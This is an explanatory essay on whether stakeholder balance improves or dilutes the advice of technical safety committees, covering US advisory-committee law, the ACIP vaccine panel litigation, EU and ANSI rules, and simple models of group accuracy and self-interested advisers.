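# Does balanced stakeholder representation improve or dilute technical safety advice?

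## What balance means, and how to tell whether safety advice is good

A safety advisory committee advises officials on how dangerous something is, or what to do about the danger. Governments rely heavily on such committees. Fifty-four US agencies ran about 950 advisory committees of all kinds in 2003, with about 62,000 members, according to *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Of these committees, 208 dealt with science and technology. The European Commission has counted around 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups of its own.

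Many of these bodies must have a balanced membership, which usually means giving seats to stakeholders. A stakeholder is a person or organisation with something to gain or lose from the decision, such as a manufacturer, a trade union or a patient group. Internet bodies go further with multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, civil society and technical specialists make the rules together. Supporters expect balance to make advice both sounder and fairer, while critics think it dilutes the technical content.

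### From question to decision

*Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) describes six stages in a committee's work. Someone sets up the committee, someone picks the members, the members weigh the evidence and write advice, they deliver it, officials act on it or ignore it, and, in theory, someone evaluates the committee's performance.

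In June 2003, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) convened outside scientists to ask what developmental effects the weedkiller atrazine has on amphibians, at what exposure those effects probably begin, and how much they matter for judging the risk. The decision about atrazine stayed with the agency. Committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually vote on something broader, such as whether a drug's benefit outweighs its risk, according to an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The FDA can overrule them.

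The exposure at which atrazine starts to harm frogs is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish. Whether a drug's benefit outweighs its risk depends partly on how much risk a patient ought to run. Specialists therefore distinguish risk assessment, which means judging how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, which means deciding how much risk to accept and what to do about it, given costs and values.

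The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the classic account, divides risk assessment into four steps. Suppose furniture workshops strip paint with a solvent that may damage nerves. Hazard identification determines whether the solvent causes nerve damage at all. Dose-response assessment estimates how the chance of damage rises with the amount a worker breathes in. Exposure assessment estimates how much workers do breathe in. Risk characterisation combines these findings into a statement of how large the risk is and how uncertain that estimate is. Deciding whether to ban the solvent, cap its concentration in the air or hand out masks is then risk management.

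Risk assessment cannot be fully separated from risk management. Laboratories test animals at high doses but workers breathe low ones, so somebody must choose a mathematical model to get from one to the other, and the data may not show which model is right. The National Research Council's committee admitted that such choices can mix science with policy. It still wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct on paper, and EPA adopted the distinction in 1984, according to EPA (2015). But the committee opposed moving assessment into a separate organisation because it found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure. Its own fourteen members included an official of the car workers' union and a member from the chemical company American Cyanamid. A later study, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, found that every step involves judgment, from framing the problem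 to choosing which information to gather.

Much of the argument about balance depends on how far risk assessment can be separated from value judgments. People who think the two can mostly be separated will favour two-stage advice, in which experts first publish a risk assessment and stakeholders then negotiate what to do about it, while people who think the assessment involves value judgments throughout will want stakeholders included from the start.

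### Speaking for a group, or for oneself

An appointing body picks representative members to speak for stakeholder groups. It picks independent experts for their own knowledge and expects them to speak for nobody else. In the US, representatives bring "a particular and known bias", in GAO's words, and the conflict-of-interest statutes do not cover them. Members who give their own best judgment count as temporary government employees and must disclose their finances. Britain's Committee on Toxicity has only independent experts. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice*, members serve as individuals even if they belong to a stakeholder organisation, and a member who voices an organisation's view must say so.

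In practice, committee members' appointments often don't match the role they play. GAO found that the US departments of agriculture, energy and the interior appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, including some as representatives of a science such as biology or toxicology. A science is not a stakeholder, so the main effect was that nobody checked these people for conflicts of interest. At the first meeting of a federal earthquake committee in 2001, the members had to ask what kind of advice to give. Officials told them to advise on behalf of the government, although that was not the role they had been appointed to. In 2008 GAO reported that the guidance had become clearer but that some agencies might still be making the same mistake.

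### Nine seats, four rosters

A report that calls a committee "balanced" should say what kind of balance it means. Membership can be balanced by interest, viewpoint, discipline or region, and a rule may call for several of these at once. A ministry appointing a nine-seat committee on a paint-stripping solvent, for example, would need to know which kinds its rules call for.

| Balance by | Who takes the nine seats | What the roster may still lack |
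|---|---|---|
| Interest | Two members from firms that make or use the solvent, two from trade unions, two from patient groups, two from government, one from a university | More than one person who can read a toxicology study |
| Viewpoint | Three scientists who have argued that present exposure harms workers, three who have argued that it does not, three who have taken no position | Anyone but toxicologists; anyone who has seen a workshop |
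| Discipline | Two toxicologists, two epidemiologists, two specialists in measuring exposure, a physician, a statistician, an engineer | Any disagreement, or anyone whom the makers do not employ |
| Region | Two members from each of four regions and a chair from the capital | All of the above, if the regions send nine civil servants |

Suppose one more candidate is a northern university toxicologist who has testified in court for the solvent's makers. This person fills a toxicology seat on the discipline roster and a northern seat on the regional one. On the viewpoint roster, the testimony determines the seat. On the interest roster, if the ministry sorts people by employer, the candidate takes the university seat, and the makers end up with three friendly members instead of the two allotted to them in the table. GAO raised the same difficulty. The staff director of EPA's Science Advisory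 Board considered some academics to be aligned with industry and some experts with industry affiliations to hold an environmental perspective.

Balance also depends on how many seats each side gets. If nine in ten toxicologists think the solvent is harmful, giving each side three seats misrepresents the state of the science, but allocating seats in proportion leaves the minority view with one member or none. No formula settles which is better. The same problem arises with interests, where seats could be allocated by the number of people in each group, the money at stake, or the number of people exposed.

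US law calls for balance in "points of view", but agencies mostly balance what they can find on a CV. Of the nine committees GAO examined, all considered expertise and gender, eight considered ethnicity, eight geography and six the sector in which members worked. Only EPA consistently collected information on prospective independent members' views on the committee's subject. Some officials told GAO that expertise matters on a technical committee and viewpoints don't. GAO partly agreed but noted that experts in the same field can hold different views.

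### What balance might add, and what it might spoil

The first argument for balance is that technical experts may lack relevant knowledge. Citizens affected by a risk may have no technical training and yet "have essential information", as the National Academies put it. On the solvent committee, for example, the union's member might know that workshops switch off the extractor fans in winter to save heat. The measurements in the exposure assessment would then be wrong, and no toxicologist would have noticed.

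Another argument for balance is that people who start from different places catch one another's errors. *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design* (Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues, 2018), which gathered six reviews covering 444 studies, gives this modest support. On the whole, groups from several medical specialties did better than groups from one, which tended to drift to extreme positions after discussion. But the six reviews were of low or moderate quality, and mixed groups did less well on technically demanding material. The comparison also concerns disciplines, so it doesn't show what happens when a manufacturer and a trade union join the panel.

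Hoffman and colleagues also consider legitimacy, meaning that the process respects stakeholders' differing values, is unbiased and treats opposing interests fairly. Legitimacy can conflict with the authority of science. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, observes in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that people expect scientists to see the world the same way in Japan as in Brazil, and also expect every culture to have an equal say. Some defenders of participation dislike basing the case for it on legitimacy. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) published an argument that officials wrongly treat participation as only a matter of democratic process, when it matters just as much to the quality of decisions.

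Critics make three complaints. The first is of lowest-common-denominator outcomes, in which members weaken the advice to what the least willing member or group will accept. The second is of capture, in which an organised interest controls a committee's advice through appointments, numbers, money or information. The third is of marginalised dissent, in which technical dissent (a reasoned objection on the facts by members with relevant expertise) neither changes the advice nor appears in it.

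The stage at which a committee compromises matters a great deal. Suppose the toxicologists think a solvent starts to damage nerves at 5 parts per million in the air, the makers' members say 50, and the committee settles on 20. That may be a reasonable legal limit, since a limit has to trade health against cost, but as an estimate of where damage begins, it is a number that no study supports and no member believes. The committee's rules affect how strongly members are pushed towards such a compromise. Some committees have voting blocs, classes of members whose votes count separately so that each class can stop a proposal. The default outcome, which is what happens if the committee agrees on nothing, also matters a lot. If the solvent stays on sale without a limit until everyone signs, the makers are under little pressure to agree.

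### How to tell good advice from bad

Hoffman and colleagues separate the quality of advice, meaning whether it is scientifically adequate and accurate, from its relevance to the decision and its legitimacy. A committee can do well on one and badly on another, so evidence that balance makes people trust the advice is not evidence that it makes the advice more accurate. Researchers have three ways to judge accuracy, and each misses something.

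The simplest test of safety advice is whether later evidence agrees with it. For a solvent limit, that could mean checking health records fifteen years later. This is slow, and it confuses bad judgment with bad luck, since a committee that put the chance of harm at one in ten was not necessarily wrong if the harm occurs. The test is also lopsided, because if the ministry bans the solvent, nobody breathes it and nobody learns whether the ban was needed. Even when later evidence exists, it can be hard to interpret. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found six drugs that a committee voted down at one meeting and endorsed at a later one. The votes alone do not show whether the first committee was wrong or the company came back with better data.

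A second panel of independent experts can review the same file the committee had, to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This keeps luck and later discoveries out of the comparison. But agreement does not prove the advice right, because panels drawn from the same small field may share its mistakes, and disagreement does not show which panel was right. Medicine uses expert panels in a similar way, to reach a diagnosis from several test results. Behdinan and colleagues summarise a review of 81 articles on the practice, which found that most were unclear about critical aspects of how the panel had worked.

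The most rigorous test of advice is how accurately the experts answer questions with known answers. The standard version is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, in which experts first answer seed questions whose answers only the organisers know. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions concerned past changes in food prices and the real ones concerned future changes. Experts typically give three values for each quantity: a low one that the truth should fall below 5% of the time, a middle one that it should fall below half the time, and a high one that it should exceed 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values fall in the four resulting intervals. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. With q questions,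 expected shares pᵢ and observed shares sᵢ, it is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2q Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). A perfect match scores 1, while an overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 true values in the intervals scores about 0.006. An expert's weight in the pooled estimate is the calibration score multiplied by a score for how narrow the ranges are.

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 cases, and performance weights did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the results with the method's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Small tests are also noisy. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 takes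 1,546 judgments, while a typical exercise has at most a few dozen per expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts answering 20 seed questions. Well-calibrated experts received lower standard scores when the questions were related to one another. Performance weights still beat equal weights on new questions, but a tuned version that put nearly all the weight on one or two experts gained little or nothing. The method can test only risk assessment, because there is no answer key for whether a benefit outweighs a risk.

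The easiest thing to count is whether officials used the advice. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%). They offer three explanations: the advisers persuaded the agency, the advisers predicted what it would do anyway, or the agency set up the committee to get the answer it wanted. Only the first would mean that the advice had influence, and none would show that it was correct. Advice that officials ignored may also have been right.

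Acceptance by the parties is an even weaker sign of good advice, though surveys of participants make it easy to measure. Cary Coglianese, a professor of administrative law, gives the standard counterexample in *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*, published in The Regulatory Review. In the early 1990s EPA brought car makers, oil companies and environmental groups together to negotiate standards for cleaner petrol, and all of them signed. The key additive, MTBE, then turned up in groundwater across the country, and legislators and regulators moved to ban it. The case shows that parties can agree unanimously and still overlook a serious problem, but it cannot show that a panel of independent experts would have foreseen the leak.

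Coglianese also distrusts participants' satisfaction for a more general reason. Regulation exists to make firms do what they would not otherwise do, and firms are usually the best organised and most numerous participants in these proceedings. If they are satisfied, the rule may be too weak. In *Is Satisfaction Success?*, Coglianese (2002) therefore wants researchers to judge participation by the effectiveness, efficiency and equity of the resulting decisions. Few have done so. One review collected by Behdinan and colleagues covers 71 studies on involving patients and the public in writing clinical guidelines. Most of those studies examined participants' experiences, and none examined health outcomes.

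## How the rules define a balanced committee

A rule on balance has to specify whom to count, and people may be able to challenge the resulting count. Of the rules in common use, the American one has led to the most court cases, largely because it gives the appointing official wide discretion.

### What US law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972, governs most groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies. It requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced", both in the points of view that members bring and in relation to the work the committee has to do. The Act does not define a point of view, list the ones to include or set any numbers. The agency decides these matters and usually picks the members too. The Act also requires agencies to prevent the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice.

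The balance requirement covers both points of view and the committee's function, and the two can conflict. If the solvent committee has to estimate the exposure at which nerve damage begins, the makers, the workers and the patients all have points of view on the solvent, which is a reason to give each a seat. But the estimate is a toxicology question, which is a reason to fill all nine seats with people who can read a toxicology study. If the committee has to propose a legal limit instead, it must weigh cost against health, and the case for including stakeholders is stronger. An agency can therefore influence who should be on the committee by how it words the task.

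Congress let the National Academies decide for themselves whether their committees are balanced. A 1997 amendment defines balance on those committees as whatever the Academy determines to be appropriate. The general rule for agencies has no such wording, so people who sue an agency can argue that judges may review its decisions about balance.

Regulations from the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees, tell agencies to consider which groups the advice may affect, decide what expertise or perspectives would help, and then search widely for candidates. Committees that need technical expertise "should include persons with demonstrated professional or personal qualifications" relevant to the task. This wording recommends such members but does not require them, and the government has argued in court that the regulations do not bind it.

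Until December 2025 an agency also had to write a membership balance plan whenever it created or renewed a committee. The plan set out how and where the agency would look for candidates and which officials would judge the balance. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, by the federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), describes the plan for the government's vaccine advisers. Members needed expertise in immunisation practice, public health, the use of vaccines or their development. The officials who screened candidates also had to consider the spread of specialities, from paediatrics and nursing to consumer issues and state health departments. Such a plan didn't require any particular balance, but the agency had to commit itself in writing before choosing members, and outsiders could then compare the committee with the plan.

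The General Services Administration (GSA) dropped the requirement that agencies write balance plans through a rule published on 16 December 2025, which took effect the same day. *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) also covers subjects such as mail and motor vehicles, and its general aim was to remove regulations that no statute explicitly requires. GSA expected the whole package to save about $772 million over ten years, including the hours employees would no longer spend reading the deleted text or training on it. Agencies must still achieve fair balance, because the Act requires it, and they can still write plans if they want to. The revised regulation keeps the provision on broad outreach but drops an instruction to make sure that the call for nominees reaches interested stakeholder groups.

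### Representatives, experts and money

The main US conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for federal employees, including temporary ones, to take part in matters that affect their own financial interests. It covers committee members who serve as experts but not those who serve as representatives. An agency can waive the ban if it decides that its need for the person outweighs the conflict.

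The agency decides whether a member sits as an expert or a representative, and that decision determines which conflict-of-interest checks apply. A toxicologist who owns shares in the company that makes the solvent, for example, would have to sell them or obtain a waiver to sit as an expert. The toxicologist could keep the shares and vote as the makers' representative, because the other members would know which side to expect a representative to take.

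Whether a member is labeled a representative or an expert also affects how easily anyone can check a committee for balance of viewpoint. A representative has a declared viewpoint, but an expert's paperwork doesn't record one, so an all-expert committee is the hardest kind to check.

### Does a food-safety panel need a consumer?

In the late 1980s the consumer group Public Citizen sued over the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods, which advises US officials on how to judge the safety of food from the microbes in it. The members came from government, universities and the food industry, and none came from a consumer organisation. In 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against Public Citizen by two votes to one in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, and each judge wrote a separate opinion.

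Laurence Silberman thought that courts should not decide the matter, because opinion on food safety could be divided into any number of points of view and he saw no principled way for a judge to choose which ones deserved seats. Daniel Friedman thought that courts could decide it, but he sided with the government because the committee's work was technical and the Act did not require an agency to put consumer advocates on such a panel. Harry Edwards also thought that courts could decide it, but he would have ruled for Public Citizen because the committee's advice would affect consumers and no member represented them.

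Two of the three judges believed that courts could review a committee's balance, and a different pair believed that this challenge should fail. Only Friedman and Edwards reached the question of whether a technical panel must include consumers, and they disagreed, so the leading case leaves that question open.

Whether Friedman's or Edwards's view is more persuasive depends on how much of the committee's work was risk assessment. A microbiological criterion might be the highest permissible count of a bacterium in a gram of cooked meat. Setting that limit requires estimating how illness rises with the count and deciding how much illness to accept for the sake of cheaper meat. Friedman's view is more persuasive if the committee only estimates the illness, and Edwards's if it recommends the limit.

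Other judges have also looked to the committee's function. In 1983 the same appeals court considered a survey of government waste that President Reagan had assigned to corporate executives. Groups representing people on food aid wanted to take part, but the court accepted that the survey was meant to apply business expertise to management, which did not require including them. In 2020 a district judge found that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, was not fairly balanced.

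Also in 2020, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that judges could review an EPA directive barring scientists with EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, including its air-quality committee. The court accepted that an agency can strike many different balances, but held that a judge can still determine whether a particular one is fair given the committee's task. That precedent binds federal judges in Massachusetts, where the dispute over the vaccine committee began.

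### The vaccine committee

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended which vaccines Americans should get, and when. Its advice goes to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Medicaid and a federal programme that buys vaccines for children also follow the committee's lists.

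On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, which he presented as a way to restore public trust in vaccines. He announced the first replacements two days later and appointed more in September, January and February. He also removed representatives of outside medical organisations from the working groups that review evidence and draft recommendations, saying the organisations were special interest groups. In 2025 the new committee voted to recommend removing the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines, to replace the routine recommendation of COVID vaccines with individual decisions, and, by 8 votes to 3, to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative.

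The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In a preliminary ruling on 16 March 2026, before a full trial, Murphy found that they would probably succeed in showing that the new committee was not fairly balanced.

Judge Murphy began with the committee's function, which is to advise on vaccines. Its charter, which Kennedy had signed, calls for members with knowledge of immunisation and public health, or expertise in using vaccines, researching them or assessing their safety and efficacy. Murphy then went through the members one by one.

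| Members | What the judge found | Their appointments |
|---|---|---|
| 6, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician | No evidence of relevant vaccine expertise | Suspended |
| 3: a professor of operations management, an early mRNA researcher and a tuberculosis epidemiologist | Some arguably relevant experience, but too little to count as expertise | Suspended |
| 4 others | No fault with their expertise | Suspended |
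| 2 who joined after the medical groups had asked for the order | Assumed qualified, without examination | Left in place |

On this count, six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and the judge had only assumed it for two of those six. Many of the others were distinguished in their own fields, but in his view a committee of non-experts cannot be balanced, because its members do not hold points of view within the relevant expert community. On that view, members must first have the relevant expertise, and balance is then assessed among those who do.

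The appointment process also counted against Kennedy. Selecting a member had usually taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, ethics forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy took office in February 2025, so the first replacements had less than four months of vetting, even if it began the day he took office. His department also had not published a call for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

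Silberman objected in 1989 that a judge had no principled way to choose which points of view mattered. Murphy answered this well by holding the government to the charter and balance plan that its own officials had written, instead of choosing himself.

The ruling has weak points. The government had supplied little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that a fuller record might show more relevant expertise. His threshold is also debatable, since the epidemiologist had 115 peer-reviewed publications and more than twenty years of research on infectious disease, and the balance plan listed expertise in public health as one of several ways to qualify. The plan also mentions consumer issues, which is hard to reconcile with requiring vaccine expertise from everyone, unless the consumer member is also a vaccine specialist.

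More importantly, Murphy did not assess whether the members' points of view were balanced. The medical groups alleged that most of the new members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines, but the ruling rests on expertise and process, and Murphy did not reach the separate claim of undue influence. Fifteen vaccine specialists who agreed about everything would meet his threshold, and the ruling gives no method for deciding whether they would be balanced. It also does not settle whether people affected by the advice deserve seats. Murphy relied on earlier cases that describe the balance requirement as a protection for those people, but only to explain why the medical groups could sue. His reason for finding that the groups would probably win was the new members' lack of expertise.

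Another limit of measuring balance against the agency's own documents is that the agency can rewrite them. Murphy quoted a charter revised on 3 December 2025, with a filing date of 1 April 2026, and found no material difference from the previous version. Such charters generally last two years, so a secretary who dislikes the list of required expertise has regular chances to change it. A looser list would make the same fifteen people easier to defend, although the Act's own requirement would still apply.

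Officials may also try to bypass the committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from seventeen to eleven without a recommendation from ACIP. Murphy suspended that change as well, because Congress had named ACIP in the laws on insurance, Medicaid and veterans' benefits, a protection most advisory committees don't have.

### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the thirteen appointments. The Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) sets out four main arguments:

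- An appointment is not "final agency action", the only kind of decision that the relevant statute lets courts review. Committee members only recommend, and nothing has legal effect until the CDC director adopts the recommendation.
- For the same reason, the medical groups have no injury that entitles them to sue. Their costs come from the director's decisions and from the choices of insurers, doctors and patients.
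- No settled standard exists for judging fair balance, and Murphy applied none when he reviewed each member's qualifications afresh.
- The order was too broad. It removed members whom the judge had not found unqualified and left the committee without a quorum, when he could have suspended only as many appointments as it took to cure the imbalance.

The first argument has some force, since bad advice that a director rejects harms nobody. But if the court accepts it, opponents of an unbalanced committee would generally have to wait until an official acted on its advice and then challenge that decision, losing the chance to correct the committee before it gave the advice. The Justice Department also says that the 2020 EPA precedent doesn't help the medical groups, because EPA had issued a written directive that excluded a whole class of scientists, whereas Kennedy made a series of individual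 choices. On that reasoning, an official could avoid review by not putting an exclusion policy in writing.

Murphy suspended all the members because he thought that choosing which ones to suspend would mean designing a committee by veto, which would be more intrusive than letting the department start again. He also refused the medical groups' request to ban meetings and did not forbid new appointments. The department nonetheless argued in its opening brief that he had "crossed the line between judicial review and executive staffing", as quoted in Freedom 96.9's *Trump administration asks appeals court to let Kennedy pick vaccine panel members*.

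The First Circuit heard the case on 6 October 2026. According to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, some of the three judges had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, and found it hard to tell "what harm this relief was designed to address". The court appears to have issued no decision by early December 2026. It could decide the case on whether an appointment is reviewable, or on the remedy, without interpreting "fairly balanced".

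Meanwhile the dispute has left the country without working vaccine advisers. ACIP did not meet between the ruling and the hearing, and it cancelled two meetings. The government says that any new members would probably need the court's approval. Without a quorum, the committee cannot recommend a newly licensed vaccine, so coverage that depends on its recommendation cannot begin. The older vaccination schedule applies by default, and the medical groups prefer it to Kennedy's. Suspending a whole committee to enforce balance would do much more harm in a field with no acceptable older advice to fall back on.

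### The European Commission's expert groups

The European Commission adopted its current rules for expert groups in May 2016. They are more explicit than the American Act about who is speaking for whom. Every member falls into one of five types:

- individuals who serve in a personal capacity and must act independently
- individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholder organisations share
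- organisations, which can be companies, trade unions, charities, universities or consultancies
- authorities of the EU's member states
- other public bodies, such as international organisations and EU agencies

Each type of member has different duties. People who serve in a personal capacity must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Organisations, and individuals who represent a shared interest, must be listed in the EU's public register of lobbyists. Government bodies face neither requirement. A reader of the membership list can therefore tell whether a university toxicologist sits as an independent expert or represents the chemical industry. The different types do not have to serve on the same committee, and the EU's AI Act later created separate bodies for independent scientists and stakeholders.

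The rules on balance itself are less strict. Commission departments must aim, as far as possible, for a high level of expertise and a balanced representation of relevant know-how and areas of interest, and also seek balance by geography and gender. They may take into account the group's task, the type of expertise it requires and the response to the public call for applications. The response to the call matters most in practice. If forty companies and two patient groups apply for seats, an official can cite the applications to explain why the group leans towards industry. A small charity may not have an employee to spare for Brussels, and the rules let officials count its absence as a reason for the imbalance.

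Enforcement is also weaker than in the United States. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, began an inquiry into the composition of expert groups in 2014 and pressed for binding rules, which the Commission then adopted in part. The Ombudsman can criticise a group's composition and recommend changes, but cannot suspend members the way Murphy suspended thirteen. A department can therefore keep an unbalanced group if it is willing to accept the criticism.

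### The one-third rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sets numerical limits. This private body accredits the organisations that write voluntary US standards, for example for ladders or electrical equipment. Under its *Essential Requirements*, no single interest category should make up more than one third of the group that votes on a safety standard, or a majority of the group that votes on any other standard. The organisation writing the standard must consider at least three categories: producers, users and a general-interest category for everyone else.

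With only three categories, a group meets the one-third limit only if each has the same number of seats, so its membership must be a multiple of three, such as nine or twelve. If one member of a nine-member group resigns, the two categories that lost no one each hold three of eight seats, or 37.5%, and the group is over the limit. A ten-member group needs at least four categories, since none can hold more than three seats.

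Going over the limit doesn't automatically invalidate the group's work. The organisation has to look for more members from the missing categories, unless ANSI has approved a different formula. People affected by a standard can appeal, first to the organisation and then to ANSI, which can refuse to recognise the standard. An outsider can therefore enforce the rule without going to court, and can show a breach by counting the members in each category.

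The rule leaves the definition of the categories open. On a nine-seat solvent committee, the organisation could treat the solvent's makers and the workshops that use it as separate categories with three seats each, leaving two for trade unions and one for a university. No category would exceed a third, yet businesses with money at stake would hold six of the nine seats. If makers and workshops were one category, they would be limited to three seats between them. ANSI requires categories to be distinct and to cover everyone materially affected, which gives the unions grounds for a complaint, but it does not specify how to divide stakeholders into categories.

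The same problem affects individuals, since the organisation's own definitions determine whether the northern toxicologist who testified for the solvent's makers counts as general interest or as a producer. The rule also has no equivalent of the American Act's reference to a committee's functions, so a group could satisfy the one-third limit without including anyone who had studied the solvent's effects on nerves.

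## When mixed membership makes a judgment more accurate

A committee can follow any of these rules and still misjudge the solvent. Mixed membership improves a judgment when the added members make different mistakes from the existing ones and know enough for their opinions to be worth counting.

### Why different mistakes help

The classic argument for asking a group comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, whose jury theorem dates from 1785. It concerns a yes-or-no question on which every member votes, for example whether the solvent damages nerves at the exposures found in workshops. Suppose all members are equally likely to be right, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than any single member, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. With nine members who are each right 70% of the time,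 the chance that at least five are right is

Σ C(9,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9, which is about 0.90.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so the committee does worse than any one of its members.

Independence is hard to achieve, because specialists in one field read the same studies and often trained in the same departments. Suppose the published studies are sound on four questions in five, and each member is right 80% of the time on those. On the remaining fifth of questions, the leading studies mislead everyone, and each member is right 30% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right only 80% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if the members were independent. A committee of ninety-nine would do no better, because adding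 members of the same kind doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Someone who doesn't rely on the misleading studies might correct it, such as the union member who knows about the extractor fans.

New members also need to know something about the question. Five specialists who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 84% of the time. Adding four members who guess lowers that to 76%. Adding four who are each right 60% of the time leaves it at 84%, so newcomers can be somewhat better than chance and still not make the group more accurate.

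Many safety questions have a numerical answer, such as the exposure at which damage begins. Suppose each of the nine members gives an estimate equal to the truth, plus a personal bias, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 parts per million (ppm), and the committee reports the mean. Averaging nine independent estimates cuts the noise variance from 9 to 1 but does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. The expected squared error is the square of the average bias plus one ninth of each member's noise variance.

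| How the nine members lean | Noise (ppm) | Average bias (ppm) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean +3 | 3 | +3 | 10 |
| Five lean +3, four lean −3 | 3 | +0.33 | 1.11 |
| Four lean −6, four lean +1, one is neutral | 3 | −2.22 | 5.94 |
| All are neutral | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five lean +3, four lean −3, all less expert | 6 | +0.33 | 4.11 |

In this example, replacing a one-sided panel with a mixed one removes almost nine tenths of the error. The panel in the third row is even more symmetrical, with four members on each side and one neutral member, but its error is more than five times as large as the second row's because one side is much more biased than the other. Rules on balance equalise the number of seats, which cancels bias only if the two sides' biases are of similar size.

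A panel of neutral specialists is the most accurate, though only slightly more so than the mixed panel. An official who could identify neutral specialists would therefore gain no accuracy by balancing the panel. But neutrality is hard to recognise, especially when agencies do not ask independent experts what they think about the subject.

The last row shows the effect of filling seats with less expert people. Their noise is twice as large, and the error nearly quadruples even though their leanings still cancel. That panel does better than nine specialists only if the specialists share a bias of more than about 1.8 ppm. Much of the dispute about balance is about whether the specialists' shared bias outweighs the expertise a committee loses by giving some of their seats to others, and an appointing official rarely knows the size of either.

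### Why opposed advisers can reveal more than one

In the averaging example, every member reports an honest estimate, but a member with a stake in the outcome might not. If the makers' representatives know that the committee will take the mean, they can raise it by naming a figure higher than the one they believe, and the unions' representatives can do the opposite.

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, worked out when a decision maker gains from consulting a second self-interested adviser. Applied to solvents, their model has an official who wants to set a limit exactly at the threshold where damage begins. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 ppm, and the official's loss is the square of the gap between limit and threshold. The advisers know the threshold exactly. Each wants a limit a fixed distance above or below it, and everyone knows those distances.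 The advisers speak once each, in turn and in public, and then the official decides.

Suppose first that the official has a single adviser, sent by the makers, who wants the limit 10 ppm above the threshold. The official can't trust a precise figure, since the adviser would add 10 to it. Vague advice can still be honest. In the most informative equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone), the adviser reveals only whether the threshold is above or below 30 ppm, and the official sets the limit at 65 if it is above and 15 if it is below. If the threshold is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from both limits. Below 30 the adviser prefers 15 and above 30 prefers 65, so the adviser has no reason to lie, but the official learns very little.

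A union adviser, who wants a limit below the threshold, now speaks before the makers' adviser. The official accepts the union's figure unless the makers' adviser objects and names one at least 20 ppm higher, in which case the official accepts the higher figure.

Suppose the threshold is 40. If the union adviser says 40, the makers' adviser, who wants 50, gains nothing by objecting, because the lowest figure an objection can name is 60, which is as far from 50 as 40 is. If the union adviser says 35, the makers' adviser can object with 55, which is much closer to 50. The limit then becomes 55, which is worse for the union than the 40 it would have got by telling the truth. The official therefore learns the exact threshold whenever it is below 80. Above 80 the method fails, because an objection would have to name a figure above 100, which the official knows is impossible. The strength of the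 union adviser's bias doesn't matter, as long as the bias is towards a lower limit.

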